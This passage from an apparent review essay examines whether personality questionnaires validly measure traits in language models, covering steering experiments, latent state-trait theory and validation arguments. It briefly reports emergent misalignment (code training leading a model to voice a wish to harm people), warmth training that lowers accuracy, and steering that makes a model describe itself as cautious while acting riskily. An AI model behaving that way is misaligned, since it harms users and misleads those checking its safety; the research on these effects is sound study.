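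In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B while it worked as an agent that could run code, search the web or ask the user for help. Yap built vectors for five traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference, and tested them in 50 scenarios. At a steering strength of 2, the autonomy vector cut questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised other actions from 0.30 to 2.10.

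Yap found that all five vectors mainly changed whether the model acted on its own or deferred to the user. This could mean that a single trait, agency, underlies the other five. But Yap measured the effect of every vector mainly by counting the model's questions to the user and its other actions, so the experiment was likely to find an axis that runs from asking to acting. To show that persistence and autonomy are the same, Yap would need a separate measure of persistence, such as how often the model retries a failed step.

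Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) compared how the same interventions affected questionnaire answers and behaviour in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They used four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and two questionnaires, one about the Big Five and one about willingness to take risks. They measured behaviour with two laboratory games in which players risk losing their winnings by turning over more cards or pumping up a balloon further. They built steering vectors in nine ways and counted an effect only if it exceeded the average effect of random directions by more than 3.5 standard deviations. The table shows how many combinations of method, language model and test passed this threshold.

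| Source of the vector | Questionnaire answers | Behaviour in the games |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taking or matching Big Five personality | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 24 of 32 | 11 of 16 |
| The language model's own choices in a game | Weak and inconsistent | 16 of 16 |

Vectors built from personality descriptions made the models describe themselves as risk-takers but did not make them take more risks, even when applied more strongly. This is strong evidence that these vectors do not correspond to an attribute that affects both answers and actions.

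The vectors built from game instructions seemed to do better, but they were fat-handed, meaning that they changed more than the trait they targeted. One instruction, to flip as many cards as possible, mentions quantity as well as risk. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for such by-products, including quantity and response format, and removed them from the vectors. The vectors built from game instructions then kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour, while those built from the models' own choices kept 74%.

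Steering with those own-choice vectors comes close to the experiment that the causal theory calls for, and the questionnaire answers mostly did not change with the behaviour. But a vector built from choices in one game, cards or balloons, kept only 7% of its effect in the other, so it hardly represented a general willingness to take risks. There was little reason, then, to expect it to change answers to a questionnaire about that trait.

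Kocielnik and colleagues also combined a vector that changed behaviour with one that changed self-descriptions. When they reversed the self-description vector, behaviour and answers moved in opposite directions in 69–89% of cases, depending on the model. A language model could thus claim to be more cautious while taking more risks, which matters to anyone who uses questionnaires to check whether a system is safe. The result is weaker evidence about how answers and behaviour are normally connected, because interventions can also separate things that normally go together.

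It is more informative that no vector clearly moved both, though this result covers only linear directions, nine methods and one trait in fairly small models. "Risk-taking" may also refer to several different things. Eronen (2024), in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, gives the example of impaired concentration, which can mean that a person's mind goes blank, that unwanted thoughts intrude, or that the person drifts off topic. If each of these affects different questionnaire items, impaired concentration itself causes none of the answers. Similarly, there may be no single quantity that leads a model to turn over cards, pump balloons and agree that it enjoys dangerous sports.

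### Changing a trait by further training

The effects of further training last from one conversation to the next and can extend to behavior far from the training task. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues found that training a language model to write insecure code also led it to express a wish to harm people. They used the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. Ibrahim and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training language models to be warmer made them less accurate.

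A realist about traits might see such spillover as evidence of a common cause. Warmth training could strengthen an inclination to please the user, which produces both kind words and a reluctance to correct mistakes. But one behaviour could instead affect the other directly, as in a network model. For example, opening a reply with sympathy may make a blunt correction less likely to follow. Or the training could be a broad intervention that changed warmth and accuracy separately, for instance because the warm replies in the training data were also vaguer.

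Ordinary scores cannot distinguish between these explanations, since each predicts a warmer and less accurate language model, but two experiments on the network could. Both require a direction that captures how the training changed the model's warmth, which the researcher finds using conversations without factual questions. In the first experiment, the researcher returns the retrained model to its original position along this direction, then measures its accuracy. In the second, the researcher does the same but also writes a warm opening into each reply.

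| Explanation | Accuracy with warmth set back | Accuracy with warmth set back and a warm opening written in |
|---|---|---|
| An inclination to please causes both | Recovers | Recovers |
| Warm words lead to inaccurate ones | Recovers | Stays low |
| The training changed them separately | Stays low | Stays low |

The predictions assume that the direction captures the whole change in warmth, including any inclination to please behind it. If it captures only the warm wording, setting it back could leave accuracy low even if there is a common cause. A researcher should therefore also find a direction for the change in accuracy and check whether setting that back removes the warmth. The explanations can also be true together. If accuracy recovers halfway, part of the spillover may come from a common cause and the rest from something else.

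A simpler way to check whether the training was too broad is to train one copy of the model on warm replies and another on replies that give the same facts in a neutral tone. If both copies lose accuracy, the warmth of the replies did not cause the loss. If only the warm copy does, the loss is related to warmth, but it could still come from either a common cause or the effect of warm words on the text that follows them.

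The possible causes of emergent misalignment are easier to narrow down. If a language model expresses a wish to harm people in a conversation that contains no code, insecure code in the context can't be the cause. The training must have changed something in the weights that affects both the model's code and its hostile statements, or changed several things at once. Marks and colleagues suggest that a language model is like an author who writes characters. If so, the training might have made the model more likely to write a malicious character, which would be a common cause of the insecure code and the hostile statements. In that case, a single direction found from the hostile statements alone should also control how secure the code is.

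Training may connect behaviour and self-description more firmly than steering does. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a study by Betley and colleagues in which fine-tuning language models on risky choices could lead them to describe themselves as risk-seeking. This result is closer to what a valid questionnaire requires than their own steering results, because the self-description followed the change in behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues think training may strengthen a connection that is weak in the original network. If so, a questionnaire might detect traits that a developer has recently trained into a language model and miss those it already had. But the training could also have changed the choices and the self-descriptions separately, as warmth training may have done with tone and accuracy.

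### Whether a direction normally produces the answers

A successful steering experiment shows that adding v is enough to change the answers. It doesn't show whether differences along v cause the answers to differ without steering, just as moving a car by pushing it doesn't show what normally makes the car move.

Suppose a language model's average answer to an item is 4.5 when it plays an outgoing character and 2.0 when it plays a shy one, and that adding a large amount of v raises the shy character's answer to 4.5. The researcher then sets the position along v to the same value for both characters. If the answers become 3.4 and 3.0, the gap has shrunk from 2.5 to 0.4, so v accounts for about 84% of the difference between the characters. If they become 4.4 and 2.0, v accounts for only 4%, and the network must normally distinguish the characters in some other way. Adding v can't distinguish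 these two cases, because it raises the shy character's answer to 4.5 in both.

This tests for mediation, meaning that one variable affects an outcome through another. The test also needs controls. Fixing the position along a random direction should leave the gap almost unchanged, and the language model should still be able to answer unrelated questions.

In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) show how much evidence researchers can collect without a test of this kind. Their data came from 272 Taiwanese students who answered seven questionnaires on subjects such as empathy, loneliness and the Big Five. Each of 14 versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 read a student's answers to one questionnaire and predicted that student's answers to the other six.

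In Llama 8B Instruct, a linear formula could predict many of the students' other scores from the activations. Of 96 predictions, 78 were statistically significant, and the average correlation across all 96 was 0.29. Hsu and colleagues also found a direction for each of the questionnaires' 16 scales. In Qwen 14B Instruct, scales that went together in the students' own answers tended to have similar directions. The similarities between the directions correlated 0.66 with the correlations between the scales.

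That correlation was never above 0.14 in the seven base models. Yet the scales were also related in the answers from the base version of Qwen 14B, on average about 28% more strongly than among the students. A network can evidently give such answers even when its directions aren't arranged in the human pattern. This weakens the case that the arrangement produces the answers in the instruction-tuned version, though the two versions might work differently.

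Hsu and colleagues also ran exploratory steering experiments. In one run with Llama 8B Instruct, the effects of each scale's direction on the other scales correlated 0.28 with the human pattern. In another, which used directions found by a different method, the correlation was 0.14 and not statistically significant. They state that neither result shows mediation. They could test for mediation by holding a direction constant while the language model reads different students' answers, then checking whether its predictions still differ between students.

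The character description that overrode steering in Frising and Balcells' experiment could still have worked through v, if it moved the activations far enough along v. Suppose the model chooses extraverted statements whenever its position along v is above zero, and the description moves it to 1.0. A dose of −0.4, about the largest the researchers could use before the text broke down, would leave it at 0.6, and its choices would not change. If the description hardly moved the activations along v, it would have to work through something else. The researchers could check how far it moves them by recording the activations with and without the description, which requires no further steering.

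Kocielnik and colleagues removed directions from the activations at every layer, but they mostly measured how much of a steering vector's effect survived, rather than how much of the ordinary difference between cautious and adventurous answers did. When they removed their twelve by-product directions while the models answered questionnaires, steering almost stopped working, whereas removing random directions did no harm. But removing the twelve directions also changed the answers of unsteered models, so it may have damaged the models' ability to answer at all.

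Yap's vectors for eagerness to use tools and for handling risk show that a vector can predict the level of a trait without controlling the trait. Both came from the same layer and predicted about equally well whether a prompt called for a high or low level of the trait, accounting for 79% and 80% of the variation. The tool-use vector made the agent use more tools, but the risk vector only reduced the agent's activity and never redirected it.

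A failed intervention is not conclusive either, because it may come at the wrong moment. Yap's autonomy vector had a large effect when added throughout the conversation, a smaller one when added only while the network processed the prompt, and no detectable effect when added only while the network generated its reply. Whether the network would ask or act was apparently determined before it produced its first word. A researcher who had added the vector only during the reply would have wrongly concluded that it did not affect behaviour.

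## Separating trait from state: weights and conversational context

A steering experiment changes the activations and leaves the context alone. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed and the context changes from one conversation to the next, so a score from a single conversation reflects both the lasting influence of the weights and the temporary influence of the context. Psychologists face the same problem with people, who may describe themselves differently after a party than after a funeral. Rolf Steyer and colleagues developed latent state-trait theory in the 1990s to address this problem, and presented the theory to personality researchers in *Latent state-trait theory and research in personality and individual differences* (1999).

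### States, traits and error

A latent state is the average score a person would get by taking the same test over and over in the same situation. A latent trait is the person's average over situations. Heo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models*, write the definitions as expected values:

latent state τ = E(Y | person, situation),
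latent trait ξ = E(Y | person),
state residual ζ = τ − ξ,
error ε = Y − τ.

The observed score is therefore Y = ξ + ζ + ε. Suppose Anna's extraversion score would average 32 over all situations and 40 at weddings, and she scores 41 at a wedding. Her trait (ξ) is 32, the wedding (ζ) adds 8 and error (ε) adds 1.

The three parts are uncorrelated by definition, so their variances add up to the variance of the scores. Three coefficients describe the shares:

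consistency = Var(ξ) / Var(Y),
occasion specificity = Var(ζ) / Var(Y),
reliability = consistency + occasion specificity.

If the trait accounts for 30% of the variance in scores, the situation 50% and error 20%, then consistency is 0.30, specificity is 0.50, and reliability, the share of variance not due to error, is 0.80. Scores from two equivalent tests taken in one sitting would correlate 0.80. Scores from the same test taken on two days, in unrelated situations, would correlate 0.30, and a researcher who expected stable scores would wrongly call it a poor test.

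Researchers estimate these shares from the correlations. The correlation across days (0.30) gives the trait's share, the gap between it and the same-day correlation (0.80) gives the situation's share, and the rest is error. This takes at least two tests per occasion, because with only one, the situation's effect can't be separated from error. In simulations by Heo and colleagues, an analysis with one test per occasion underestimated reliability by about half when situations mattered a lot. Low consistency is easier to fix, by averaging scores across situations. With ten unrelated situations, the trait variance stays at 30, but the situation variance falls to 5 and the error variance to 2, so consistency rises to 0.81.

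*A theory of states and traits* (Geiser, Steyer and colleagues, 2015) revised the definitions to refer to a person at a particular time, partly because "there is no person without a past". A year of living abroad may change Anna's average over all situations, and therefore her trait. A trait in this sense need not last for life, but it must belong to the person as she is now, whatever situation she is in. The revision also makes states and traits specific to a method, so Anna's extraversion as she rates it may differ from her extraversion as her friends rate it.

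A trait defined this way is an average, which exists whether or not anything inside the person produces it. High consistency therefore does not meet the causal theory's conditions for validity, because a stable response bias would raise consistency just as extraversion would.

### Do weights and context correspond to trait and state?

In the obvious mapping from human testing to language models, the weights correspond to the person, the context to the situation, and the random choice of tokens to measurement error. Retraining would then correspond to the kind of experience that changes a person's traits.

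The treatment of error works very well for language models. If a network gives a probability of 0.1 to the answer 5, 0.6 to 4 and 0.3 to 3, its latent state in that context is 3.8 and its error variance is 0.36. Anyone with access to the probabilities can calculate this state, whereas in a person it is hypothetical. Sampling noise doesn't count as an effect of the situation, because the context is identical on every draw. Setting the temperature to zero removes the noise but also replaces the state with the most likely answer, 4, so a change of context that moved the average from 3.8 to 3.6 might not show.

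*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) measured this noise by giving GPT-5-mini the same requests three times. Across 15 survey outcomes, stable differences between personas accounted for an average of 82.5% of the variance, and differences between runs accounted for 17.5%. The 82.5% is a reliability rather than a consistency, because the situation never changed.

The weights are a less convincing person. What they fix is a response to every possible context, and a trait is an average of those responses, which depends on how often each context occurs. Here are two invented language models with extraversion scores from 1 to 5:

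| | Casual chat | Coding | Trait if 20% of use is chat | Trait if 80% of use is chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| B | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

B is more extraverted than A if most users are programmers, but less extraverted if most users want to chat. A's extraversion would therefore rise if its developer attracted more users who want to chat, even if its weights stayed the same. The same is true of people in principle, but a person's situations are part of that person's life, while other people choose a language model's situations. A realist about traits is unlikely to accept that a change of users changes the trait. The realist needs something in the weights that makes one model more extraverted than the other in every context, and A and B do not differ in that way.

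A system prompt, the standing instructions that a company puts before every conversation, could count as part of the situation or part of the respondent. Suppose that, of every 100 units of variance in scores across many products, 10 come from the weights, 40 from the system prompt, 30 from the rest of the conversation and 20 from sampling. If the respondent is the network alone, consistency is 0.10 and specificity is 0.70. If the respondent also includes the system prompt, consistency is 0.50 and specificity is 0.30. Reliability is 0.80 either way. A customer who wants to know what a finished product is like should include the system prompt in the respondent, while a company choosing a network to build on should leave it out.

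The arithmetic needs care when prompts affect different networks differently. *EigenBench* (2025), a method for comparing the values of language models, divides the variance of a score T between the language model m and the persona in its prompt:

Var(T) = Var[E(T | m)] + E[Var(T | m)].

The last term is the persona's share of the variance. If one language model scores 2 as a shy persona and 4 as an outgoing one, and another scores 4 and 2, both models average 3, and so do both personas. The formula assigns all of the variance to the persona, although all of it comes from the interaction between model and persona.

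Notes that an AI agent saves and rereads are harder to classify as trait or state. They are part of the context, but they can affect every later conversation, much as a year abroad can have a lasting effect on a person. A workable convention is to treat whatever stays the same across the situations one wants to generalise over as part of the respondent.

### A study that would estimate the shares

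Researchers who study people often do not know what situation each respondent was in. Tinhof and Mayer (2025), in *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible*, explain that the state residual then mixes the effect a situation has on everyone with the effect it has on particular people. To separate them, researchers have to put everyone into the same known situations on more than one occasion. In their example, 425 people rated their negative emotions twice, about 11 days apart, each time separately for everyday life and for the internet.

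Such a design is much easier to run with language models. A researcher could put 20 of them into the same 40 contexts, such as a spreadsheet task, a quarrel and a conversation with a bereaved user. In each context every language model would take two parallel tests, ten times each, always from a fresh copy of the conversation. That makes 16,000 administrations. The variance might divide like this:

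| Source | Variance | Part of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between language models, averaged over contexts | 30 | Trait |
| Effects of a context on all language models | 35 | State residual |
| Effects of a context on particular language models | 15 | State residual |
| Differences between repeated samples | 20 | Error |

These are the shares from the earlier example, with the situation's 50 units now split in two. A company that wants a language model for one known use can ignore the 35-unit piece because it applies to every candidate. Stable differences make up 30 of the remaining 65 units, or 46%.

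Repeated samples isolate the noise, and parallel tests show whether an effect depends on the wording of the items. If a quarrel lowers agreeableness on one set of items but not the other, the effect comes from the wording of those items. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) used part of this design, with ten repeated samples and 30 prompt wordings for each language model and question. It also treated the spread of answers as undefined when a language model refused to answer, since ten refusals would otherwise look like perfect stability. Averaging over more samples and wordings reduces the share of the error due to each. But as *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out, repeating a test at one temperature never removes the effect of choosing that temperature, however many times it is repeated.

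*Measure what Matters* (2025) used situational judgement tests, in which a respondent chooses what to do in a described scenario. The scenario accounted for about 39% of the variance in answers and the persona for about 3.7%. Because the analysis left out combinations of persona and scenario, the residual 57% could contain noise, persona-specific reactions to scenarios, or both.

Even in the full design, the variance shares depend on which contexts the researcher picks. If the contexts' effects were twice as large, their variance would rise from 50 to 200 and consistency would fall to 0.12, even though the language models hadn't changed. A single language model has no consistency coefficient, however steady its character, because the coefficient depends on differences between models. Researchers also couldn't tell whether a quarrel had made a model less agreeable or had changed how it interpreted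 the items. And if a company updated its model during the study without announcing it, a lasting change would look like an effect of the situation.

### Repeated administrations in two languages

In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Sha, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models seven questionnaires in Chinese and in English, five times in each language. They sent each of the 157 items in a separate request. The answers were highly reproducible across runs, though Kimi-K2's were somewhat less consistent than the other models'.

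In latent state-trait terms, five runs of one prompt repeat one situation, so they show that there is little noise but don't measure stability across situations. Sha and colleagues also calculated reliability over the items within each language model. A language model that always rejects cruel statements and always accepts fair ones will have high reliability by this measure, even if every other model answers the same way.

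Their identification test is better evidence of stable differences. They trained classifiers to recognise each language model from four of its runs and tested them on the fifth. The best classifiers were right about 84% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Classifiers trained on English answers recognised the models from their Chinese answers up to 78% of the time, and those trained on Chinese answers recognised them from English ones up to 73% of the time. So a large part of what distinguishes these nine language models stays the same across the two languages. These differences may not be traits, because the classifiers could use any quirk in the 157 answers, including response bias and which answers were missing.

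The researchers repeated a request up to five times if the reply was a refusal or otherwise unusable, but 13% of items still had no answer. For Kimi-K2, 34% of answers were missing in English and 6% in Chinese. The researchers averaged the remaining items, so scores could differ between languages partly because they came from different items. They also tried an alternative prompt two months after the original, so a change in the answers could reflect the new wording or an update to the product.

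Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable result in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*. Language models' scores varied more on retesting than people's did, and depended more on how the items were worded. They conclude that a language model's personality is "distributed" and driven by its input. The sensitivity to wording supports this conclusion, but variation between identical requests doesn't, because with fixed weights it is sampling noise that a researcher can average away.

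### How much of human behaviour is state?

Developers who want language models to imitate people need to know how much people vary. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) collected three posts from different communities by each of 1,667 Reddit users. For each post, they used two separate methods to extract features, from which GPT-4o filled in questionnaires as if it had written the post. They found that 72–74% of the variance in the questionnaire scores was within people, which they described as state, and 26–28% was between people.

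Both figures are doubtful. Even if there were no stable differences between people, the average of three posts would still vary by chance, with a third of the variance of single posts. Counting this chance variation as differences between people would put their share of the variance at (1/3) / (1/3 + 1), or 25%. Harry and colleagues warn that their 26% is probably an upper bound. Harry and Feng (2026) later corrected for this bias in *Personas Are Not People* and got about 1% for the Big Five.

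Neither analysis separates state from error, so the other 99% of the variation can't all be attributed to state. Comparing the two extraction methods gives a rough check, because two measures of the same post should share whatever trait and state it expresses. Their scores for the same characteristic correlated only 0.06 on average. Both methods did find more neuroticism in posts to communities about depression and suicide, so some of the variation follows the situation, but most of it is probably error or specific to one method.

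People answering the short IPIP extraversion scale describe how they generally are, so they average over situations themselves, whereas a Reddit post reflects a single occasion. This difference can explain why the scale has a correlation of 0.75 over a year while the between-person share for Reddit posts is 1%. A language model with no memory of its other conversations can't average over them, so its answer about how it "generally" is comes from its training and the current context.

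Harry and colleagues also call language models "state-blind". They gave GPT-4o and two smaller language models 127 questions, each with either no description of the user or one of six, such as anxious and vulnerable or driven and assertive. Adding any description changed the replies, but which description they used made little difference (p = 0.054). The experiment tested whether a language model adapts to the user's state, not whether it has states of its own. It also didn't contrast trait with state, because no user appeared in two different moods. The replies were compared by similarity in meaning, which could easily miss a kinder tone.

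### Identity as a state

Harry and Feng argue that simulated people fail because their personas never change. A real person may be a careful employee in the morning and a joking friend at dinner. They add this active identity to the usual parts:

behaviour = f(stable attributes, active identity, situation) + noise.

They had Claude Haiku 4.5 simulate the Reddit users in three ways and compared how much of the variance in Big Five scores came from differences between people.

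| | Between-person share |
|---|---|
| Real posts | 1% |
| Fixed persona | 91% |
| Fixed persona, with the community named | 80% |
| Identity chosen to suit the person and the community | 29% |

Fixed personas clearly made the simulated users too uniform, but the gap between 91% and 1% exaggerates the problem. The scores for real posts contain a lot of error, which lowers their between-person share. If only about 6% of the variance in those scores is common to both extraction methods, 1% would be about a sixth of that common variance. The 29% is also a poor summary because it averages a near-perfect match on extraversion, shares of 49–59% on three traits, and an estimate of −25% on neuroticism, which is impossible for a share.

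The paper's main result is a proof. Part of how a real person reacts to a situation is peculiar to that person, beyond what their general type and demographics would predict. A simulation with a fixed persona depends only on the persona, the situation and noise. If neither the persona nor the choice of situation carries information about the peculiar part, the simulation cannot correlate with it, however large the language model. The conclusion follows, but the assumption does most of the work, and a persona built from someone's behaviour in many situations would violate it. Harry and Feng allow for small leaks of information ε₁ and ε₂ with the bound

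|covariance| ≤ 4M² √((ε₁ + ε₂)/2),

where M is the largest possible deviation. The bound is loose. With M = 1, a total leak of 0.02 nats (about 0.03 bits) permits a covariance of 0.4, when the maximum is 1. In the Reddit data, none of the three simulations tracked people's peculiar reactions to any useful degree. The correlations averaged 0.03 or less, below the 0.04 or so that the test could reliably detect.

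The proof limits how closely a language model with a fixed persona can match a particular person's variation across contexts, but not how much the model itself can vary. A chatbot could therefore have strong, repeatable states of its own and still be a poor imitation of any real person.

Harry and Feng's other experiment comes closer to showing such states. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated advertisements for a clinical trial as 6,632 simulated people. By chance, 479 of them answered sometimes with an identity wary of medical institutions and sometimes with another, such as one focused on their own health. The wary identity lowered their ratings by 1.2 to 2.4 points on a five-point scale. The weights and the simulated person were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the context. But the prompt described the wariness in words, and the model may just have followed that description. To test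 whether a situation alone can bring out a wary state, a researcher would have to change only the situation and see whether answers shift on items unrelated to it.

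## Validation without a claimed cause: nomological networks and interpretive arguments

The causal theory of validity requires experiments that most users of personality tests will never run. A company choosing a chatbot usually sees only its answers, and psychologists can rarely change a person's traits on purpose. Under older approaches to validation, researchers don't have to show that the trait exists and causes the answers. They can check whether test scores relate to other variables as a theory of the trait predicts, or they can set out the reasoning from a score to a decision and test each step.

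### How a network gives a construct its meaning

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote about attributes such as anxiety, for which no single outcome can settle whether a test measures them correctly. They call such an attribute a construct, and they hold that defining it means stating its nomological network, the laws that relate it to other constructs and to observations. These laws can be statistical, but some must involve observations, because otherwise no evidence could count against the network.

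In their main example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students dread failing too. The scores also correlate 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers, 0.55 with how badly people think after painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. They hardly correlate with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Varied results like these are stronger evidence than several similar ones, because few other constructs would produce all of them.

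If a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the network may be wrong, or the study may have been badly designed. A researcher who then changes the network has in effect redefined the construct, and needs new data to test the new version.

Cronbach and Meehl also discuss coaching, and their reasoning applies well to language models. If coaching improves pupils' schoolwork along with their scores, the rise in scores supports the test as a measure of ability, but if it improves only the scores, the test is a poor measure. Similarly, a developer who fine-tunes a chatbot on kind self-descriptions has only coached it for the test, unless it also becomes kinder to users.

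The same paper shows how to set limits on a construct's share of the variance in test scores. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge and 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity. Squaring these correlations shows that at least 16% of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity and about 36% is relevant, so creativity's share lies between 36% and 84%. The lower limit is tentative, because the task and the test might also share something other than creativity.

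### From networks to arguments

In the 1950s, testing experts recognised separate types of validity. A test had criterion validity if it predicted some outcome, content validity if its items were a fair sample of a subject, and construct validity if its scores fitted a theory. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* (Shaw and Crisp, 2011) describes how these types became a toolkit, with different methods for different tests. Samuel Messick wanted to unify them, and in 1989 he defined validity as a single judgement of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from scores and the actions they take. Evidence of every type contributes to this judgement, including evidence about the social consequences of testing.

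Hathcoat (2013) explains in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment* that Messick thought some constructs refer to traits that exist whether or not anyone describes them, while others are useful even though they correspond to nothing real. Critics complained that his unified view of validity gave test developers little idea of where to start collecting evidence or when to stop.

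Michael Kane's solution was to make the required evidence depend on the claim, so that bolder claims need more. The test developer first writes out an interpretive argument, the chain of inferences from the answers to the conclusion, and then evaluates each inference in a validity argument. In Hathcoat's example, a teacher who uses 20 questions about hypothesis testing to measure achievement in a course may need to show only that the questions match the course's objectives. Someone who interprets the same scores as aptitude for statistics needs much stronger evidence.

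Kane's interpretive argument typically has four steps. Scoring turns the answers into a number. Generalisation uses that number to estimate the average the respondent would get over all similar items and occasions. Extrapolation uses this average to predict behaviour outside the test, and the decision step bases a choice about what to do on that prediction.

### A high agreeableness score and a customer-support job

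Suppose a company gives a chatbot an agreeableness scale with six forward-keyed and four reverse-keyed items. The chatbot scores 46 out of 50, and the company concludes that the chatbot suits customer support.

| Link | Assumption | Evidence that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The answers depend on what the items say | The answers follow the labels or order of the options |
| Generalisation | Other items, wordings and conversations would give a similar score | The score drops when the wording changes |
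| Extrapolation | Chatbots that describe themselves as kind treat customers kindly | Across chatbots, scores are unrelated to ratings of support conversations |
| Decision | Kinder treatment of customers makes for better support | Kinder chatbots grant improper refunds or leave mistakes uncorrected |

A preference for high numbers can't explain the chatbot's score of 46, so that objection to the scoring link fails. A chatbot that answered 5 to every item would score 6 × 5 + 4 × 1, or 34. A habit of describing itself favourably could explain the score, and this would matter at the extrapolation link, where the company needs the chatbot's description of itself to match how it treats customers.

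To check generalisation, the company might repeat the test with 20 different wordings and option orders. If the scores average 39 with a standard deviation of 5, the first result was high by chance. The average has a standard error of 5 / √20, or 1.1, so the chatbot's general level is probably between 37 and 41. Another chatbot that scored 42 on its only test might well be more agreeable by this measure.

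To justify the extrapolation, the company needs ratings of support conversations from several chatbots with different scores. Kocielnik and colleagues' experiments are a reason for caution, because steering vectors built from personality descriptions changed what language models said about themselves but not how they behaved.

The decision can be wrong even if the chatbot is kind. Suppose that in every 1,000 conversations it satisfies 80 more customers than its rival but grants 30 more improper refunds of $40 each. If the company values each satisfied customer at $5, it gains $400 in satisfaction and loses $1,200 in refunds. The conclusion also becomes less certain with each link in the chain. If each of the four links independently has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

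The company could also skip the questionnaire, have raters score several hundred trial conversations, and choose a chatbot based on the ratings. Employers give personality tests partly because they can't try out every applicant for a month, but trial conversations with a chatbot cost little. The company would still need to check that the raters agree and that the trial customers resemble real ones, but its choice would not depend on whether agreeableness exists. If it advertised the chatbot as agreeable, or counted on its patience in untested situations, it would be making a larger claim, and Kane's approach would require evidence about the trait itself.

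### What correlations between questionnaires can show

The fullest attempt to supply such evidence is *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Serapio-García and colleagues gave 18 language models two Big Five questionnaires, with 300 and 44 items, and 11 tests of related characteristics such as aggression and creativity. They collected 1,250 response profiles from each model, each covering 419 items, for a total of 523,750 answers per model.

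They looked at whether two tests of the same trait agree (convergent evidence) and whether tests of different traits agree much less (discriminant evidence). The table shows the average correlation between matching scales on the two questionnaires, and how far it exceeded the average size of the correlations between scales for different traits.

| Language model | Matching scales | Lead over non-matching scales |
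|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Llama 2 70B (base model) | 0.00 | −0.02 |

Serapio-García and colleagues required a lead of at least 0.40, and five of the 18 language models reached it. All six base models failed, with correlations of 0.05 or less between matching scales. Among post-trained models, larger ones generally did better.

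The scores also correlated with other characteristics much as they do in people. In Flan-PaLM 540B, for example, conscientiousness correlated 0.74 with valuing achievement and 0.73 with valuing conformity. On Cronbach and Meehl's account, these are successful predictions, but they are not very varied, because they all concern answers to questionnaires. A language model trained on many descriptions of hard-working people could produce both sets of answers from what it learned about such people. Serapio-García and colleagues similarly suggest that the mechanisms behind language understanding also help language models imitate human traits. This would explain why larger models did better.

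The design may also have inflated the correlations. Each profile used the same instruction and response format in every test, so a language model's reaction to a format could affect all its scores. GPT-4o's scales for different traits correlated about 0.42 on average, ignoring the sign. The 1,250 profiles also contained only 50 different self-descriptions. If only the self-descriptions conveyed personality, the effective sample size was closer to 50 than to 1,250, and the typical chance correlation between unrelated scales was 0.14 instead of 0.03.

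Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, show that such checks can be easy to pass. They gave four older language models 13 statements about Amazon's product recommendations, covering how useful and easy to use they are and whether the respondent will buy from Amazon again. Each run began with a random answer to a random item, and the language model answered the remaining items in the same conversation. The answers mostly met the usual standards for convergent and discriminant validity, though Llama 2 fell short on convergent validity. These language models had no shopping habits to report. Their answers differed between runs because of the random start and the order of the items, and correlated as expected because the language models had learned which answers go together. Li and colleagues reasonably interpret their results as evidence of psychological reasoning, which is different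 from having an attitude to Amazon.

Serapio-García and colleagues knew that agreement between questionnaires might reflect a shared method, so they also examined behaviour. They had four language models play 2,250 characters and write social media posts in those roles. Each character's prompt set the level of one trait with adjectives such as "silent" or "talkative". Separate software then estimated personality from the posts, and its estimates correlated 0.67 on average with the questionnaire scores, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

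The comparison with people is unfair because the prompts ranged from extremely low to extremely high levels of a trait. Ordinary people differ much less, which lowers correlations. The prompts could also account for the entire result. The prompted level correlated at least 0.80 with the questionnaire scores in 11 of the 12 language models tested, and about 0.77 on average with the estimates from the posts. If the prompt were the only link between the scores and the estimates, the two should correlate at about the product of these figures, which is at least 0.62 and close to the observed 0.67. This check is rough because the figures come from partly different sets of prompts.

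The study shows that a capable language model can play a character consistently in different formats, which is useful for writing game characters or simulating survey respondents. The correlations are also compatible with the character having a trait that causes everything it says in a conversation. But they come from comparing characters within one language model, so they are no evidence that the scores can be used to compare the default personalities of two chatbots. The published abstract limits its claim of validity to "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations".

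### Whether the case for networks extends to traits

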